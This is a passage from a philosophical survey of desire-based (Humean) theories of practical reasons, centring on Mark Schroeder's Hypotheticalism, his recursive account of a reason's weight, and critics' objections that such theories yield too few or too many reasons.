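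| Universality | Not met: some possible desires give no support | Met only if people like Liz have such a desire or are not moral agents | Met if nobody can be an agent without the desire and morality always serves it |
| Independence from particular desires | Met if the hypothesis is true | Met if several different desires would do and none is essential | Not met |
| Weight | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
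| Right explanation | Doubtful: the explanation is that wrongdoing frustrates one's aims | Better, since it concerns other people's claims on us, but it still relies on wanting their regard | Depends on the desire |

The revised proposal comes closer to a moral explanation because it begins with what others may reasonably expect, but it gives up some of the universality that made Schroeder's answer attractive. The original hypothesis would establish more if true, but its third step fails in the strict form, and neither Schroeder nor his critics have shown that the weaker form holds for moral actions.

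This does not yet show that anyone's moral reasons are weighty. If a reason's weight varied with how well the action promotes the desire, the reason to help Katie might be no weightier than the reason to take a route with a tiny chance of getting you home by six. Schroeder himself says such a reason is hardly worth taking into account.

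## How weighty a desire-based reason is

Whether universal reasons can be weighty depends on what gives reasons their weight. Most Humeans accept what Schroeder calls Proportionalism, the view that when a desire explains a reason, the reason's weight varies with the strength of the desire and with how well the action promotes it.

### Proportionalism

Both halves of the view seem true of Ronnie. The more he loves dancing, the weightier the reason the dancing gives him to go to the party. If he could dance in many other places tonight, going to this party does less for his desire, and his reason to go is weaker. The view also fits the drive home, where the reason to take Compromise gets weaker as the chance of arriving by six falls.

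But Proportionalism could leave a universal reason with almost no weight. The view doesn't supply a formula, so suppose for illustration that a reason's weight is the strength of the desire, from 0 to 10, multiplied by the difference the action makes to the probability of satisfying it. Liz wants an amusing evening with a strength of 8, and torturing a child would raise her chance of one from 0.2 to 0.7. Her reason to torture him weighs 8 × 0.5 = 4. Suppose also that the overdetermination hypothesis is true, and that torturing a child gets in the way of the other things she wants. She wants coffee tomorrow morning with a strength of 5, and the torture would lower her chance of getting it by 0.002. This reason not to torture him weighs 5 × 0.002 = 0.01. If a hundred desires each added as much, the total would be only 1, and on the Balancing View she ought to torture the child.

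Everyone could have a reason like this, so universality alone doesn't answer the too-few-reasons objection. The reason's weight would also vary, since someone who loves children would have a much weightier reason than Liz. Schroeder wants the reason not to murder to be equally good for everybody, so he has to reject Proportionalism.

### What it is for a reason to be weighty

Schroeder doubts that Humeans accept Proportionalism merely by generalizing from the example of Ronnie. He thinks a challenge from Sarah Broadie gives them a better motive. She wrote that anyone who denies that stronger practical commitments go with stronger desires must say what else makes some commitments stronger than others. A Humean who wants to explain reasons in non-normative terms seems to owe a similar explanation of their weight, and strength of desire is an obvious candidate.

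Schroeder replies that this argument needs Proportionalism to explain what being weighty consists in, not just which reasons are weighty. He thinks we already know something about this, since Ronnie's weightier reasons are the ones on which he ought to place more weight when deciding what to do. The word "ought" seems to mean the same here as in "Ronnie ought to go to the party", so we should want one account of both. According to Schroeder, reasons explain what Ronnie ought to do, so they should also explain how much weight he ought to place on his other reasons. An account in terms of strong desires would apply only to the claim about weight.

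A Proportionalist can object that this gets the order of explanation wrong. Perhaps Ronnie ought to place more weight on the dancing because it is already a weightier reason, in which case its weight can't consist in the fact that he ought to do so. Schroeder has to reply that his account explains more, and he looks for support outside the debate about desires.

### Tom Grabit and his twin

His example, adapted from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, is about reasons for belief. You walk past the library and see Tom Grabit come out, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle. What you saw is a good reason to believe that he has stolen a book. Then you learn more:

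1. Tom has an identical twin, Tim, and you can't tell them apart. This isn't evidence that Tom is innocent, since thieves can have twins, but it is a reason to place less weight on what you saw.
2. Their mother said this morning that Tim is in Bangkok all week. This is a reason to place less weight on the fact that Tom has a twin, so what you saw regains much of its weight.
3. Mrs Grabit is a notorious liar. This is a reason to place less weight on what she said, so the twin matters again, and your reason to believe that Tom is the thief gets weaker.

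The twin weakens your original reason but doesn't eliminate it. If there were a third identical brother, Tam, what you saw would be an even weaker reason, and it couldn't get weaker unless it were still a reason with only two brothers.

The weight of a reason depends on the reasons to place more or less weight on it, their weight depends on further reasons, and so on. Schroeder points out that the chain eventually ends, because we run out of facts that bear on it. If Tim is in town, it no longer matters what his mother said. If you look again and notice film cameras and a director shouting "cut", it doesn't matter how many brothers Tom has.

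### Where the regress stops

Stated simply, the account is circular. One reason outweighs another if it is correct to place more weight on it, and what it is correct to do depends on which reasons outweigh which. In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder tries to break the circle with a definition in two parts, which Nicholas Shackel examines in detail in *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2013). Where A and B are sets of reasons, A is weightier than B if and only if either:

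1. A contains at least one reason and B contains none, or
2. the right kind of reasons for giving A more weight than B, taken together, outweigh the right kind of reasons for giving B more weight than A.

On the first part, some reason outweighs no reason, which we can know without comparing any weights. The second part compares the reasons for placing weight on each of the original reasons, and either part may apply to that comparison.

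For example, let A be what you saw outside the library and B be Tom's reputation for honesty. You were standing close to him, which is a reason to place more weight on A. If there is no reason of the right kind to place more weight on B, then by the first part, the reason to place more weight on A is weightier, since any reason outweighs none. By the second part, what you saw therefore outweighs his reputation.

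### The right kind of reason

The definition counts only the right kind of reasons to place weight on something. If Ryan can't stand Katie, he may have plenty of reasons to place little weight on her need. If those reasons counted, her need could be a very light reason for him, and Schroeder would have gained little by rejecting Proportionalism.

Evers quotes Schroeder's principle for excluding reasons of the wrong kind. In an activity such as chess, where some moves are correct and others aren't, the right kind of reasons are those that everyone engaged in it has because she is engaged in it. Playing chess gives every player a reason to follow the rules. If someone offers one player money to move her rook diagonally, she has a reason to do so, but the move is still incorrect. The money is a reason of the wrong kind because other players don't have that reason.

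Placing weight on reasons is part of deciding what to do, and Schroeder assumes that all agents are engaged in this activity. So the right kind of reasons for placing weight on a reason are those that all agents share. Ryan's dislike of Katie gives a reason only to him, so it can't reduce the weight of her need. On this account, her need has the same weight for everybody because everybody shares the reasons that determine it.

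In his reply to critics, Schroeder clarifies that a reason's weight is the weight every deliberator would have the right kind of reasons to place on it, not the weight every deliberator would actually place on it. So a child's pain does not become a less weighty reason if Liz disregards it.

However, a reason could have the same weight for everyone and still be weak. If Katie's need is a weighty reason, there must be universal reasons to place a great deal of weight on it, and a Humean has to explain these by desires too. Schroeder acknowledges that he took deliberation to be the relevant activity partly for convenience, because he could then rely partly on his explanation of universal reasons.

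### Too few universal reasons, or too many

The account works only if there are neither too few universal reasons nor too many. If there were none, nobody would have the right kind of reason to place weight on anything. The second part of the definition would then always compare two empty sets, so a reason could outweigh the absence of a reason but never another reason. However much Ronnie loved dancing, his reason to go dancing could not outweigh even a trivial reason to stay at home.

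If everyone had a reason to do everything, as McPherson fears, there would always be reasons on both sides, so the first part would never apply at any higher level, and again no reason would outweigh another. Schroeder concedes this and calls it the fundamental tension in his project. He could accept very many reasons if he could say that most of them are slight, but his way of saying this fails if there are too many. McPherson suspects that one must give up either Hypotheticalism or universal reasons, and that someone who gives up universal reasons also loses this account of weight.

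Schroeder regards some parts of the account as replaceable. He treats as essential the claims that a reason's weight is the weight it is correct to place on it, that reasons of the right kind determine what is correct, and that activities generate reasons of this kind. If moral reasons apply only to moral agents, he would need a more realistic view of who counts as a deliberator.

Evers objects that universal reasons are often not the ones that matter. He imagines choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when he likes both. He had chocolate yesterday and enjoys variety, which is an excellent reason to give more weight to his liking for vanilla. But many people don't share this reason, so on Schroeder's account it is the wrong kind of reason. Evers adds that we can describe his activity as deliberating or as deliberating about ice cream, and the people engaged in each may share different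 reasons. He sees no single correct description that would settle which reasons count.

Schroeder could reply that everyone has a reason to place more weight on whatever she would like more, and that yesterday's chocolate matters to Evers because of this universal reason. Such a reason also seems necessary to explain why Ronnie's reason gets weightier as his love of dancing grows. But it may bring back the first half of Proportionalism. If deliberators ought to place weight according to what they like, Ryan's dislike of Katie seems relevant after all, and so does Liz's taste in evenings. Schroeder needs a universal reason that ties weight to liking in matters of taste but not in moral matters, and a Humean explanation of that difference.

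Evers also doubts that merely deliberating can give anyone reasons to favour helping Katie over buying an ice cream. If deliberation aimed to satisfy as many of one's desires as possible, it would be clear what a deliberator should place weight on, but that aim would not particularly favour helping Katie. If deliberation is only the activity of placing weight on reasons, it is unclear how deliberating makes Ryan's dislike irrelevant.

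### Does the definition rank any reasons?

Many useful definitions refer back to what they define, as long as each step gets closer to a starting point. We can define adding 4 to a number as adding 3 and then going up by one, and so on down to adding 1, which is just going up by one. Shackel objects that Schroeder's definition doesn't guarantee that we will reach a starting point. It takes us from one pair of sets of reasons to another, but we may never reach a pair in which exactly one set is empty. The definition therefore leaves open the possibility that a set of reasons is weightier than another only when the other is empty. Shackel calls this the problem of vacuity.

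The chain about the Grabits helps less here than it may seem to. The facts in it are easy to grasp, and they plainly run out. But to apply the second part of the definition twice, we have to compare the reasons for placing more weight on one set of reasons for placing weight with the reasons for placing more weight on another such set. Shackel doubts that we have any reliable idea what these reasons would be, or how they could help explain why an action promotes somebody's desires. If reasons run out because they become too complicated for anyone to consider, they will probably run out on both sides at once, whereas the definition needs one side to run out first.

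If the chain did always end in the right way, one of any two sets of reasons would be weightier than the other, but Schroeder wants to allow that some reasons can't be compared. Evers adds that a defeater, a fact that weakens a reason, need not take away all of its force. So even when there are no more defeaters, what is left of the reason may not be enough to outweigh the reasons on the other side.

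Shackel reports that Schroeder agrees his definition differs from ordinary recursive ones, but remains confident that it captures the most important structural fact about weight. The library example supports the idea that weight has this structure, but it doesn't show that facts about what people want would provide the reasons needed at each level.

### Does it rank them correctly?

Shackel also argues that the account gives the wrong results even if it isn't vacuous. Which reasons it is correct to place weight on depends on what one is deciding. When I am deciding whether to paint the kitchen, my reasons to paint it deserve more weight than my unrelated reasons to see a film tonight. When I am deciding whether to see the film, the reverse is true. If weight doesn't depend on the decision, the account implies that each set of reasons is weightier than the other, which is a contradiction.

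Schroeder's original formulation avoids this, because it compares only sets of reasons to do the same thing. But to find out whether I ought to paint the kitchen, I need to compare my reasons to paint it with my reasons not to. One could perhaps repair the account by saying that weight is always relative to a decision and that reasons on both sides count.

This repair leaves a further problem, because each decision is made by a particular person. Shackel observes that someone else's reason can be weightier than mine, yet I can't place weight on his reason in deciding what I will do. I can only take into account that he has it. Larry has abandoned his daughter Anne, and a stranger finds her. Larry's reason to take care of her seems weightier than the stranger's, but neither man is making a decision in which both reasons are his. So on this account, we can't say that Larry's reason is weightier,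 though Humeans were supposed to explain why his being her father makes a difference.

Shackel also raises an objection about bad reasons. Some seem worse than others, and a bad reason for doing something seems worse than none. But according to the first part of the definition, any reason outweighs the absence of reasons. As Shackel recognizes, this objection has less force because so-called bad reasons may not be reasons at all.

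### Chances of 49 and 51 per cent

Sobel argues that Schroeder's account of promotion commits him to much of Proportionalism. Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of getting what she wants if things continue as they are. Action A would give her a 49 per cent chance and action B a 51 per cent chance. B promotes her desire and A doesn't, so her desire gives her a reason to do B and none to do A. She therefore has more reason to do B.

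Now suppose that the background chance is 40 per cent. Both actions promote her desire, so it gives her a reason to do each. Schroeder's account of weight could in principle now rank her reason to do A above her reason to do B. Sobel finds this very hard to believe, because the change in the background chance has nothing to do with the relative merits of the two actions. Whenever one action serves a desire better than another, we can imagine a background chance that lies between the chances the two actions give of satisfying it. So unless the ranking changes with the background chance, the desire always gives a weightier reason for the action that promotes it better.

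The argument is persuasive, but its conclusion is weaker than Proportionalism. It ranks reasons that depend on the same desire, but it doesn't determine how much weightier one is than another or compare reasons that depend on different desires. Liz's reason to torture the child came from wanting an amusing evening, and her reason not to came from wanting coffee, so Schroeder could accept Sobel's conclusion and still deny that her reason not to torture the child must be the lighter one.

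Sobel defends the other half of Proportionalism by distinguishing desires from preferences. If I want both chocolate and vanilla ice cream, a Humean can say that I have a reason to get each without saying which reason is weightier. But if I prefer chocolate to vanilla, the only sensible thing she can say is that I have more reason to get chocolate. So Schroeder can treat weight as a separate question only if he starts from desires rather than preferences.

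Sobel thinks Schroeder should start from preferences, because Schroeder explains what a desire is by what a person notices and what moves her. Someone may prefer living to dying, and prefer not being waterboarded to being waterboarded. Those two preferences don't explain why she would choose waterboarding if the only alternative were death, but a preference for waterboarding over death does. Sobel argues that if preferences are the basic states that explain reasons, they also account for the strength of desires.

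Schroeder could agree that preferences better explain what people do, but reply that how much weight a person is disposed to give something doesn't settle how much she ought to give it. In his book he says that when someone wants the right things to the right degree, her motivation matches the weight of her reasons, which implies that people can want things too much. But the more he relies on this, the less a person's desires settle what she ought to do.

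### Reasons that a person cannot know about

In a well-known example of Schroeder's, Nate hates all parties except successful surprise parties in his honour, which he loves. His friends are waiting at his house to give him one. That fact is a reason for him to go home, but he can't know about it, because finding out would spoil the surprise and remove the reason.

A person may have a reason that would cease to be one if she learned of it, and perhaps also reasons that she can't know about at all. Olle Risberg argues in *Weighting Surprise Parties* (2015) that such reasons are troubling for the account of weight, on which a reason is weighty because it is correct to place weight on it. As long as Nate doesn't know about the party, he can't place any weight on it, and once he knows, it isn't a reason. Yet the party seems to be a good reason for him to go home, and weightier than a slight reason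 to stay at work.

Schroeder might say that the reason's weight is the weight it would be correct for Nate to place on it if he knew about it. This reply commits the conditional fallacy that Hyun finds in Manne's account of ideal advisers, because Nate would no longer have the reason if he knew about it.

A better reply is that someone Nate trusts could tell him that there is a very good reason to go home without telling him what it is. According to Shackel, Schroeder holds that the existence of a reason to do something is itself a reason to do it, though this second reason adds no weight to the first. Nate can place weight on the second reason, but it deserves a lot of weight only because the party is a weighty reason, so it can't be what gives the party its weight. The reply also doesn't apply to reasons that a person couldn't learn of even indirectly, if there are any.

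### Is the theory still Humean?

Sobel argues that if almost anything a person might do promotes some desire of hers, and the strength of her desires doesn't determine the weight of her reasons, then her desires play almost no part in settling what she ought to do. He also notices that Schroeder treats the existence of a reason differently from its weight. Whether Ronnie has a reason to go to the party depends on what he actually wants, but how weighty that reason is depends on how much weight it would be correct for him to place on it. It is hard to see why correctness should matter to the weight of a reason if it doesn't matter to whether the reason exists.

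Schroeder answers that the Humean theory is only a theory of why people have the reasons they have. Ronnie has a reason to go because he likes dancing, and how much he likes it is not part of that explanation. Proportionalism is a further claim that a Humean can reject. Schroeder's account of weight also explains the normative by the non-normative. People's desires explain their reasons, their reasons explain what they ought to do, and what they ought to do explains the weight of their reasons. Weight therefore ultimately depends on desires, but through the reasons that everyone shares.

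The disagreement is partly about what makes a desire-based theory attractive. If the aim is to explain the normative in psychological terms, Hypotheticalism is as Humean as its rivals, provided that the recursive definition works. If the attraction is that a person's reasons depend on what she cares about, how much she cares should affect how weighty those reasons are. Rieder (2016), in *Why I'm still a proportionalist*, describes Proportionalism as what many take to be the default Humean view.

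Schroeder wrote in 2007 that his account of weight was an illustration, and that Hypotheticalism could be combined with almost any reasonable view of what makes one reason weightier than another. If so, Shackel's objections to the recursive definition don't refute the theory. But Shackel thinks the theory's success depends almost entirely on the definition. A replacement would have to be compatible with explaining the normative by desires, without letting the strength of a person's desires determine the weight of her moral reasons.

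Shackel, who is sympathetic to Humean theories, considers a hybrid on which desires explain why people have reasons, but the weights of those reasons are objective facts with no non-normative explanation. The reason not to torture children could then be weighty for everyone. But a Humean who accepted unexplained facts about weight would lose her main objection to unexplained facts about reasons.

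## The objection that desires give too many reasons

According to Hypotheticalism, whenever an action would promote something a person wants, there is a reason for her to do it. But people sometimes want silly or wicked things, and then there often seems to be no reason at all for them to act on their desires. Critics therefore also object that the Humean theory gives people reasons they don't have, which is the converse of the too-few-reasons objection.

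The claim that every reason depends on a desire doesn't imply that every desire gives a reason. But a Humean who wants to exclude some desires has to say what is wrong with them, and Schroeder thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the Humean's account of desire already uses the idea of a reason, for example by counting only desires for things there is reason to want, she can't use desires to explain what reasons are. If it doesn't, it will include desires that are immoral or irrational to pursue.

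### Four odd desires

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The case tests whether a desire for something pointless gives a reason, though Rawls raised it while defending an account of a person's good as the success of a rational plan of life, not as an objection. Rawls would first look for another explanation of the man's behavior, such as that he counts grass to avoid other people. But if the man can enjoy nothing else, and there is no way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

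Heathwood could agree that the man has a reason to count, since he enjoys it, so the case is no special problem for desire-based theories. A harder case would be someone who is set on doing something pointless and gets nothing out of it.

In *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought that the disposition might explain why the man turns on a radio, but gives him no reason to do so, even when doing so has no downside for him. Unlike a reflex, the man's behaviour depends on his beliefs. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that they are wired to explosives. Quinn wasn't sure whether the disposition was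 a desire, so the case is a problem only for Humeans who think that a desire is nothing more than a disposition to act.

Schroeder's own examples involve an immoral desire and an extravagant one. His Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, so she needs to stake out victims, sharpen her axe and practise her swing. His Aunt Margaret wants to recreate, on Mars, the scene on page 78 of the November 2001 *Martha Stewart Living* catalogue. Nobody is going to give her a spacecraft, so she would have to build one in her back yard.

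If Lucille and Margaret want these things more than anything else, Proportionalism implies that they ought, all things considered, to stake out victims and build a spacecraft. Schroeder thinks this is much more clearly false than the claim that they have some reason to do these things. Since he rejects Proportionalism, he can deny that they ought to do them, but he still has to accept that they have some reason to.

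### Why it is hard to answer both objections

Schroeder hopes to show that everyone has a reason to help Katie by making it easy for a desire to explain a reason. But critics who say that desire-based theories generate too many reasons think it is already too easy, and he acknowledges that his version is especially vulnerable to their objection. If a one per cent chance of getting home by six is enough to give someone a reason to take Compromise, Margaret has a reason to do anything that slightly improves her chances of reaching Mars, and Lucille has a reason to do anything that slightly improves her chances of getting away with murder.

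A Humean who restricts which desires can explain reasons faces the opposite problem of too few reasons. If pointless desires don't give reasons, a man who wanted only to count grass would have no reasons at all, including any reason to help Katie. The overdetermination hypothesis can't explain everyone's moral reasons unless the desires of eccentric people support them too. If Lucille's desire gives her no reason to sharpen her axe, she has one fewer reason to kill, but this doesn't give her a reason not to kill.

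### A reason to eat your car

Schroeder accepts that Lucille and Margaret have reasons to pursue their aims, and tries to explain why we are inclined to deny it. His explanation is about what people convey when they talk about reasons:

1. We usually talk about reasons in order to decide what to do. If I tell you that some fact is a reason for you to do something, you will naturally assume that it is weighty enough to be worth considering. Not all reasons are. If God listed everything that counts for or against an action, the list might be infinitely long, and only the top of it would be worth reading.
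2. Weak reasons are much more common than weighty ones, so it is hardly informative to say that there is some weak reason to do something. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation should be as informative as is required. So if I say that there is a reason and don't tell you what it is, you will have further grounds to assume that it is weighty.
3. Therefore, if someone has only a weak reason to do something, it will sound false to say that there is a reason for her to do it. It should sound less false if we say what the reason is, and less false again if we add that it is a poor one.

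Schroeder tests these predictions by claiming that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds obviously false. He then explains that your car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. He adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that it would be irrational even to consider eating the car. The claim now sounds somewhat more reasonable. Likewise, it sounds odd to say that there is a reason for Margaret to build a spacecraft, but less odd to say that nobody else will get her furniture to Mars and that this is a very poor reason for her to build one.

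The argument shows that we should be cautious about our first reaction to such claims, but it doesn't show that Margaret has a reason. People need iron, which counts at least somewhat in favor of eating things that contain it. A critic can accept that we overlook many weak reasons but deny that Margaret has one. Schroeder admits that he is accepting an unintuitive result and trying to explain why it seems unintuitive.

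The explanation also works only if Margaret's reason is weak. Perhaps it is, because a spacecraft built in a back yard is very unlikely to reach Mars. But if she were a brilliant engineer with a good chance of success, Schroeder would need another basis for calling her reason weak. Shackel's *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* quotes Schroeder's admission that Hypotheticalism must include enough of an account of weight to support this reply. On Schroeder's account, Margaret's reason is weak if everyone shares reasons to place little weight on it. He would have to explain why these reasons apply to her love of magazine scenes but not to Ronnie's love of dancing.

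### Does the explanation cover evil desires?

Schroeder says that his explanation also applies to Lucille, but he works through it only for Margaret. Suppose we say that there is a reason for Lucille to wait outside a certain house. We then say what it is: the man who lives there comes home alone at midnight. Finally, we add that it is a very poor reason. To many people, the original claim will sound no better after these additions. If it does sound better, we may be thinking of her motivating reason. The man's habits may well motivate Lucille to wait there, but that doesn't mean they count in favour of waiting.

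People who deny that Lucille has a reason to wait usually mean that the fact that waiting would help her to kill someone doesn't count in its favour at all, not that her reason is too light to mention. The wickedness of an aim may prevent it from giving any reason to take the means, just as coercion may stop Sarah's promise from being a reason. Schroeder has no general objection to conditions of this sort, since he thinks that desires are themselves background conditions. But his definition excludes this one, because it doesn't restrict what a desire may be for.

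Schroeder could explain our reluctance differently. Telling Lucille that she has a reason might sound like encouraging her or beginning to excuse her, so we might refuse to say it even if it were true. But we would also refuse to say it if it were false, so our reluctance doesn't support either side. Schroeder's explanation is therefore much less convincing for evil desires than for extravagant ones. He can still deny that Lucille ought to stake out victims if his account of weight makes her reason a light one.

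### Roads and rhinoceroses

Gregory argues that Hypotheticalism also counts too many facts as reasons, even when there is nothing odd about the desire. On Schroeder's theory, the fact that a friend might drive him to work is a reason for Gregory to make friends. But other facts also help explain why making friends would improve his chances of a comfortable trip. Cars move, they stay dry inside when it rains, and the government maintains a road between his house and his workplace. Since the theory requires only that a reason be part of this explanation, each of these facts is also a reason for him to make friends. If negative facts can be reasons, then so is the fact that cars don't generally contain mischievous rhinoceroses. Gregory thinks that such facts may be background conditions or parts of reasons, but that they aren't reasons in their own right.

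Saying that the road is only a very poor reason to make friends doesn't make the claim more plausible because, as Gregory says, the road isn't relevant in the right way for it to make sense to give it any weight. He adds that the problem is worse if a reason must be enough by itself to make an action intelligible, because nobody could explain why they were making friends just by mentioning road maintenance.

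Schroeder might reply that which facts we mention depends on what other people already know. If the road had been closed for months, "the road is open again" could be a good answer to someone who asked why Gregory was suddenly being nice to drivers. In a town where rhinoceroses often got into cars, their absence would be worth mentioning too. Sobel makes a similar point about sparks and oxygen. But the reply is in tension with Schroeder's distinction between reasons and background conditions, which he based partly on what we ordinarily say about reasons. We would ordinarily say that the road's being open is a background condition.

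Schroeder could avoid this problem by requiring a reason to be the whole explanation of why an action promotes a desire. But then the fact that there will be dancing wouldn't be Ronnie's reason to go to the party, because it is only part of the explanation, which also includes the fact that the hosts will let him in. Gregory points out that each desire would then account for very few reasons, and the theory couldn't account for reasons that everyone shares. He doubts that any Humean theory can avoid giving either too many reasons or too few.

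### To the moon unaided

Bob wants to be the first human to reach the moon without using technology. In *Promotionalism, Motivationalism and Reasons to Perform Physically Impossible Actions*, Sinclair uses this case to object to theories on which desires give reasons for whatever promotes them. Bob would be much more likely to reach the moon if he left the Earth's atmosphere unaided, partly because the moon is outside it. So Schroeder's definition implies that Bob has a reason to leave the atmosphere unaided, even though doing so is physically impossible.

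A defender of Schroeder might say that desires for unattainable things don't give reasons. Sinclair replies that Bob has a reason to find out whether humans can fly unaided, although the answer will disappoint him. Attainable desires can also give reasons for impossible actions. Caterina, an American, wants to become President, and she would be more likely to succeed if she used telepathy to make every voter intend to vote for her.

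Another suggestion is that a person has a reason to do something only if trying to do it would also promote her desire. Trying to leave the atmosphere gets Bob no closer to the moon. But Sinclair imagines a man who wants to dance and is tied to a chair with bonds he can't break. Trying to go to a party won't help him dance, but he still seems to have a reason to go.

The simplest solution is to say that people have reasons only for actions that are physically possible. Sinclair considers this ad hoc, because leaving the atmosphere is related to Bob's desire just as going to the party is related to Ronnie's. But a probabilistic account of promotion may justify the restriction. Pr(p | A) is usually defined as the probability that p and A are both true divided by the probability of A, so it is undefined if A has no chance of happening. If the probabilities are objective chances, physically impossible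 actions therefore don't promote anything. However, the same is true of possible actions that the person has no chance of doing. If Liz has no chance of helping Katie, she would lack the reason to help that Humeans were trying to show she has.

Sinclair's own principle has a similar difficulty. He defines an action as physically impossible for someone if she does it in no possible world with the same past and laws of nature. If the past and the laws determine everything that happens, anything a person doesn't do is physically impossible for her in this sense, so the principle implies that she has no reason to do it. The principle therefore needs a looser definition of what a person can do.

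Schroeder denies that there are reasons for impossible actions, but one could instead accept such reasons and say that they are very light. Sinclair objects to this with two arguments from Bart Streumer. The first is that tables and chairs don't have reasons, and the best explanation is that they can't act. The second is that if there were reasons for impossible actions, our weightiest reason would plausibly be to travel back in time and prevent the Crusades, slavery and the two World Wars. Rational deliberation would then almost always lead to pointless attempts to do what we can't. Sinclair adds that if good deliberators think about their reasons, Caterina should think about telepathy, given enough time.

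A defender could answer Streumer's argument about time travel with the Balancing View, which compares actions only with their alternatives. Preventing the Crusades isn't an alternative to anything we might do today, so we can't be obligated to do it, however weighty the reason. Caterina's case is harder for Schroeder, because he accepts that good deliberators think about their reasons. A Humean who doubts this, as Sobel does, can say that thinking about telepathy would waste time.

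### Reasons that could move a person

Sinclair prefers motivationalism, the view that a desire gives a person a reason to do something if it explains why she would be motivated to do it in certain circumstances. On Alan Goldman's version, which Sinclair discusses, a fact is a reason for someone to act if, were she rational, being aware of that fact would motivate her to act because of something she cares about. Being rational means having the relevant information and coherent desires. She is motivated to do something if she would do it without conflicting motives. Bob wouldn't leave the atmosphere even without conflicting motives, so on this view he has no reason to. Sinclair argues that this holds even if being motivated only means that one would try, as some people think, because a rational person wouldn't try to do something physically impossible.

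The man in the chair is a problem for this view too. He won't go to the party unless someone frees him, whatever his other motives are, so on Goldman's version he has no reason to go. But Sinclair relied on the judgment that he has one.

Nate presents a different problem, because he can't be moved by the fact that a surprise party is waiting for him. Sinclair accepts that Nate has no reason to go home, but says that going home would be good for him and advisable. He doubts that our intuitions are precise enough to distinguish this from having a reason.

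Schroeder also describes Joel, who has many strong desires that keep him in Los Angeles, but also a desire for a particular kind of ice cream that he can get only in Madison. Joel isn't at all motivated to go to Madison, but he seems to have some slight reason to. Sinclair says that Joel would go if he had no conflicting motives. Schroeder replies that taking away everything else Joel cares about would give him a completely different psychology, and that if we may do that, we could motivate him to do anything. Sinclair answers that we may only remove motives, not add them. This is a fair reply, since removing motives would never make Joel want to go somewhere that doesn't appeal to him.

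Motivationalism doesn't help with the four odd desires. Lucille, Margaret and the grass-counter could all be well informed and coherent and still be moved to act on their desires. The radio man's disposition does nothing except move him. Motivationalism handles Gregory's road better, because learning that the government maintains it wouldn't normally move anyone to make friends. But the view makes the too-few-reasons objection harder to answer, because a child's pain doesn't move Liz, and information and coherence may not change that. Sinclair replies that it is controversial whether people like her have reasons to be moral, and that all Humean theories have trouble with such reasons.

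### Excluding some desires

Humeans can also limit the desires that give reasons. According to Smithies and Weiss, a basic desire, one not based on further reasons, is a disposition to feel attracted to something or averse to its absence. The radio man feels nothing about radios, so he has no desire to turn them on and no reason to. They also argue that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has it. The radio man could discover his disposition to turn on radios only by watching what he does, and on reflection he would find nothing in favor of doing it.

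This argument concerns subjective reasons, which depend on the person's own perspective, so it doesn't show that the radio man lacks an objective reason. A Humean can still adopt the account of desire. Ronnie likes dancing, but the radio man doesn't like turning on radios, so it is natural to say that only Ronnie is in the kind of state that explains reasons.

Quinn's diagnosis was that the radio man doesn't think turning on radios is good in any way. Smithies and Weiss reply that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food, even if it can't form beliefs about value. A Humean would also find Quinn's proposal hard to accept. If thinking that something is good is thinking that there is reason to pursue it, the Humean's account of desire would presuppose the idea of a reason, as in Schroeder's dilemma.

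Appealing to feelings doesn't exclude the other odd desires. Smithies and Weiss consider Donald Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They say he has a reason to drink it, but a much stronger reason not to, because it would make him sick. Margaret and Lucille may also feel strongly attracted to what they want.

A theory can also exclude some desires by counting only those a person would still have if she were informed and coherent. If Margaret wants her scene on Mars only because she believes that her friends could visit it, she may lose interest when she learns that they can't. But her desire may not depend on any mistake. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin asks whether basic desires can be irrational and not merely crazy. A desire for a drink of water is normally basic, while a desire to turn on the tap depends on the desire for water and a belief about how to get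 it. According to Smithies and Weiss, Hubin holds that basic desires can't be irrational in themselves, but can be instrumentally irrational when they conflict with other basic desires.

Becoming informed and coherent would therefore remove Lucille's desire only if it rested on a mistake or conflicted with other things she wants. If she knows exactly what she is doing and has arranged the rest of her life around it, her desire will survive correction, like that of the ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing others. A theory that relied on correcting desires and kept Proportionalism would then imply that she ought to stake out her victims.

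## What people would want if fully informed and rational

Lucille's ambition could survive any amount of reflection, but many desires couldn't. Williams's man wants to drink from his glass only because he mistakes the petrol in it for gin. Sobel (2009) gives two more cases in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has never wanted pineapple would love it if she tried it. Idealized-desire subjectivism deals with such cases by making a person's reasons depend on what she would want under improved conditions, such as full information and coherence. Sobel defends the view as an account of what is good for a person, but he thinks his arguments also apply to reasons for action.

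The view also suggests a new answer to the too-few-reasons objection. Schroeder's overdetermination hypothesis appeals to reasons that any desire would support. An idealizing theorist can instead hope that Liz would want to help Katie if she were fully rational, even though she doesn't now. Michael Smith, David Velleman and Julia Markovits have each looked for a concern that every agent must have, or would have if she were rational.

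### What to improve

Idealizing theorists disagree about which improvements count. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a person's good with what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. Brandt asked whether a desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" (quoted in Murphy 1999), a process of confronting it with relevant information. On Sobel's reading, Williams asked only that the person have no false beliefs and deliberate soundly, while David Lewis required an accurate imagination rather than knowledge of every truth. Smith also requires that she not be suffering from depression or apathy and that her desires form a coherent and unified set.

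Information would probably end the wish to marry the sweetheart, and vivid imagination might produce a desire for pineapple. Information can also change desires that don't rest on a mistake. In an example from Hubin's *Converging on values* (1999), a man who loves dangerous sports for their own sake learns that they frighten his family, and tries to lose the desire because he cares more about not frightening them.

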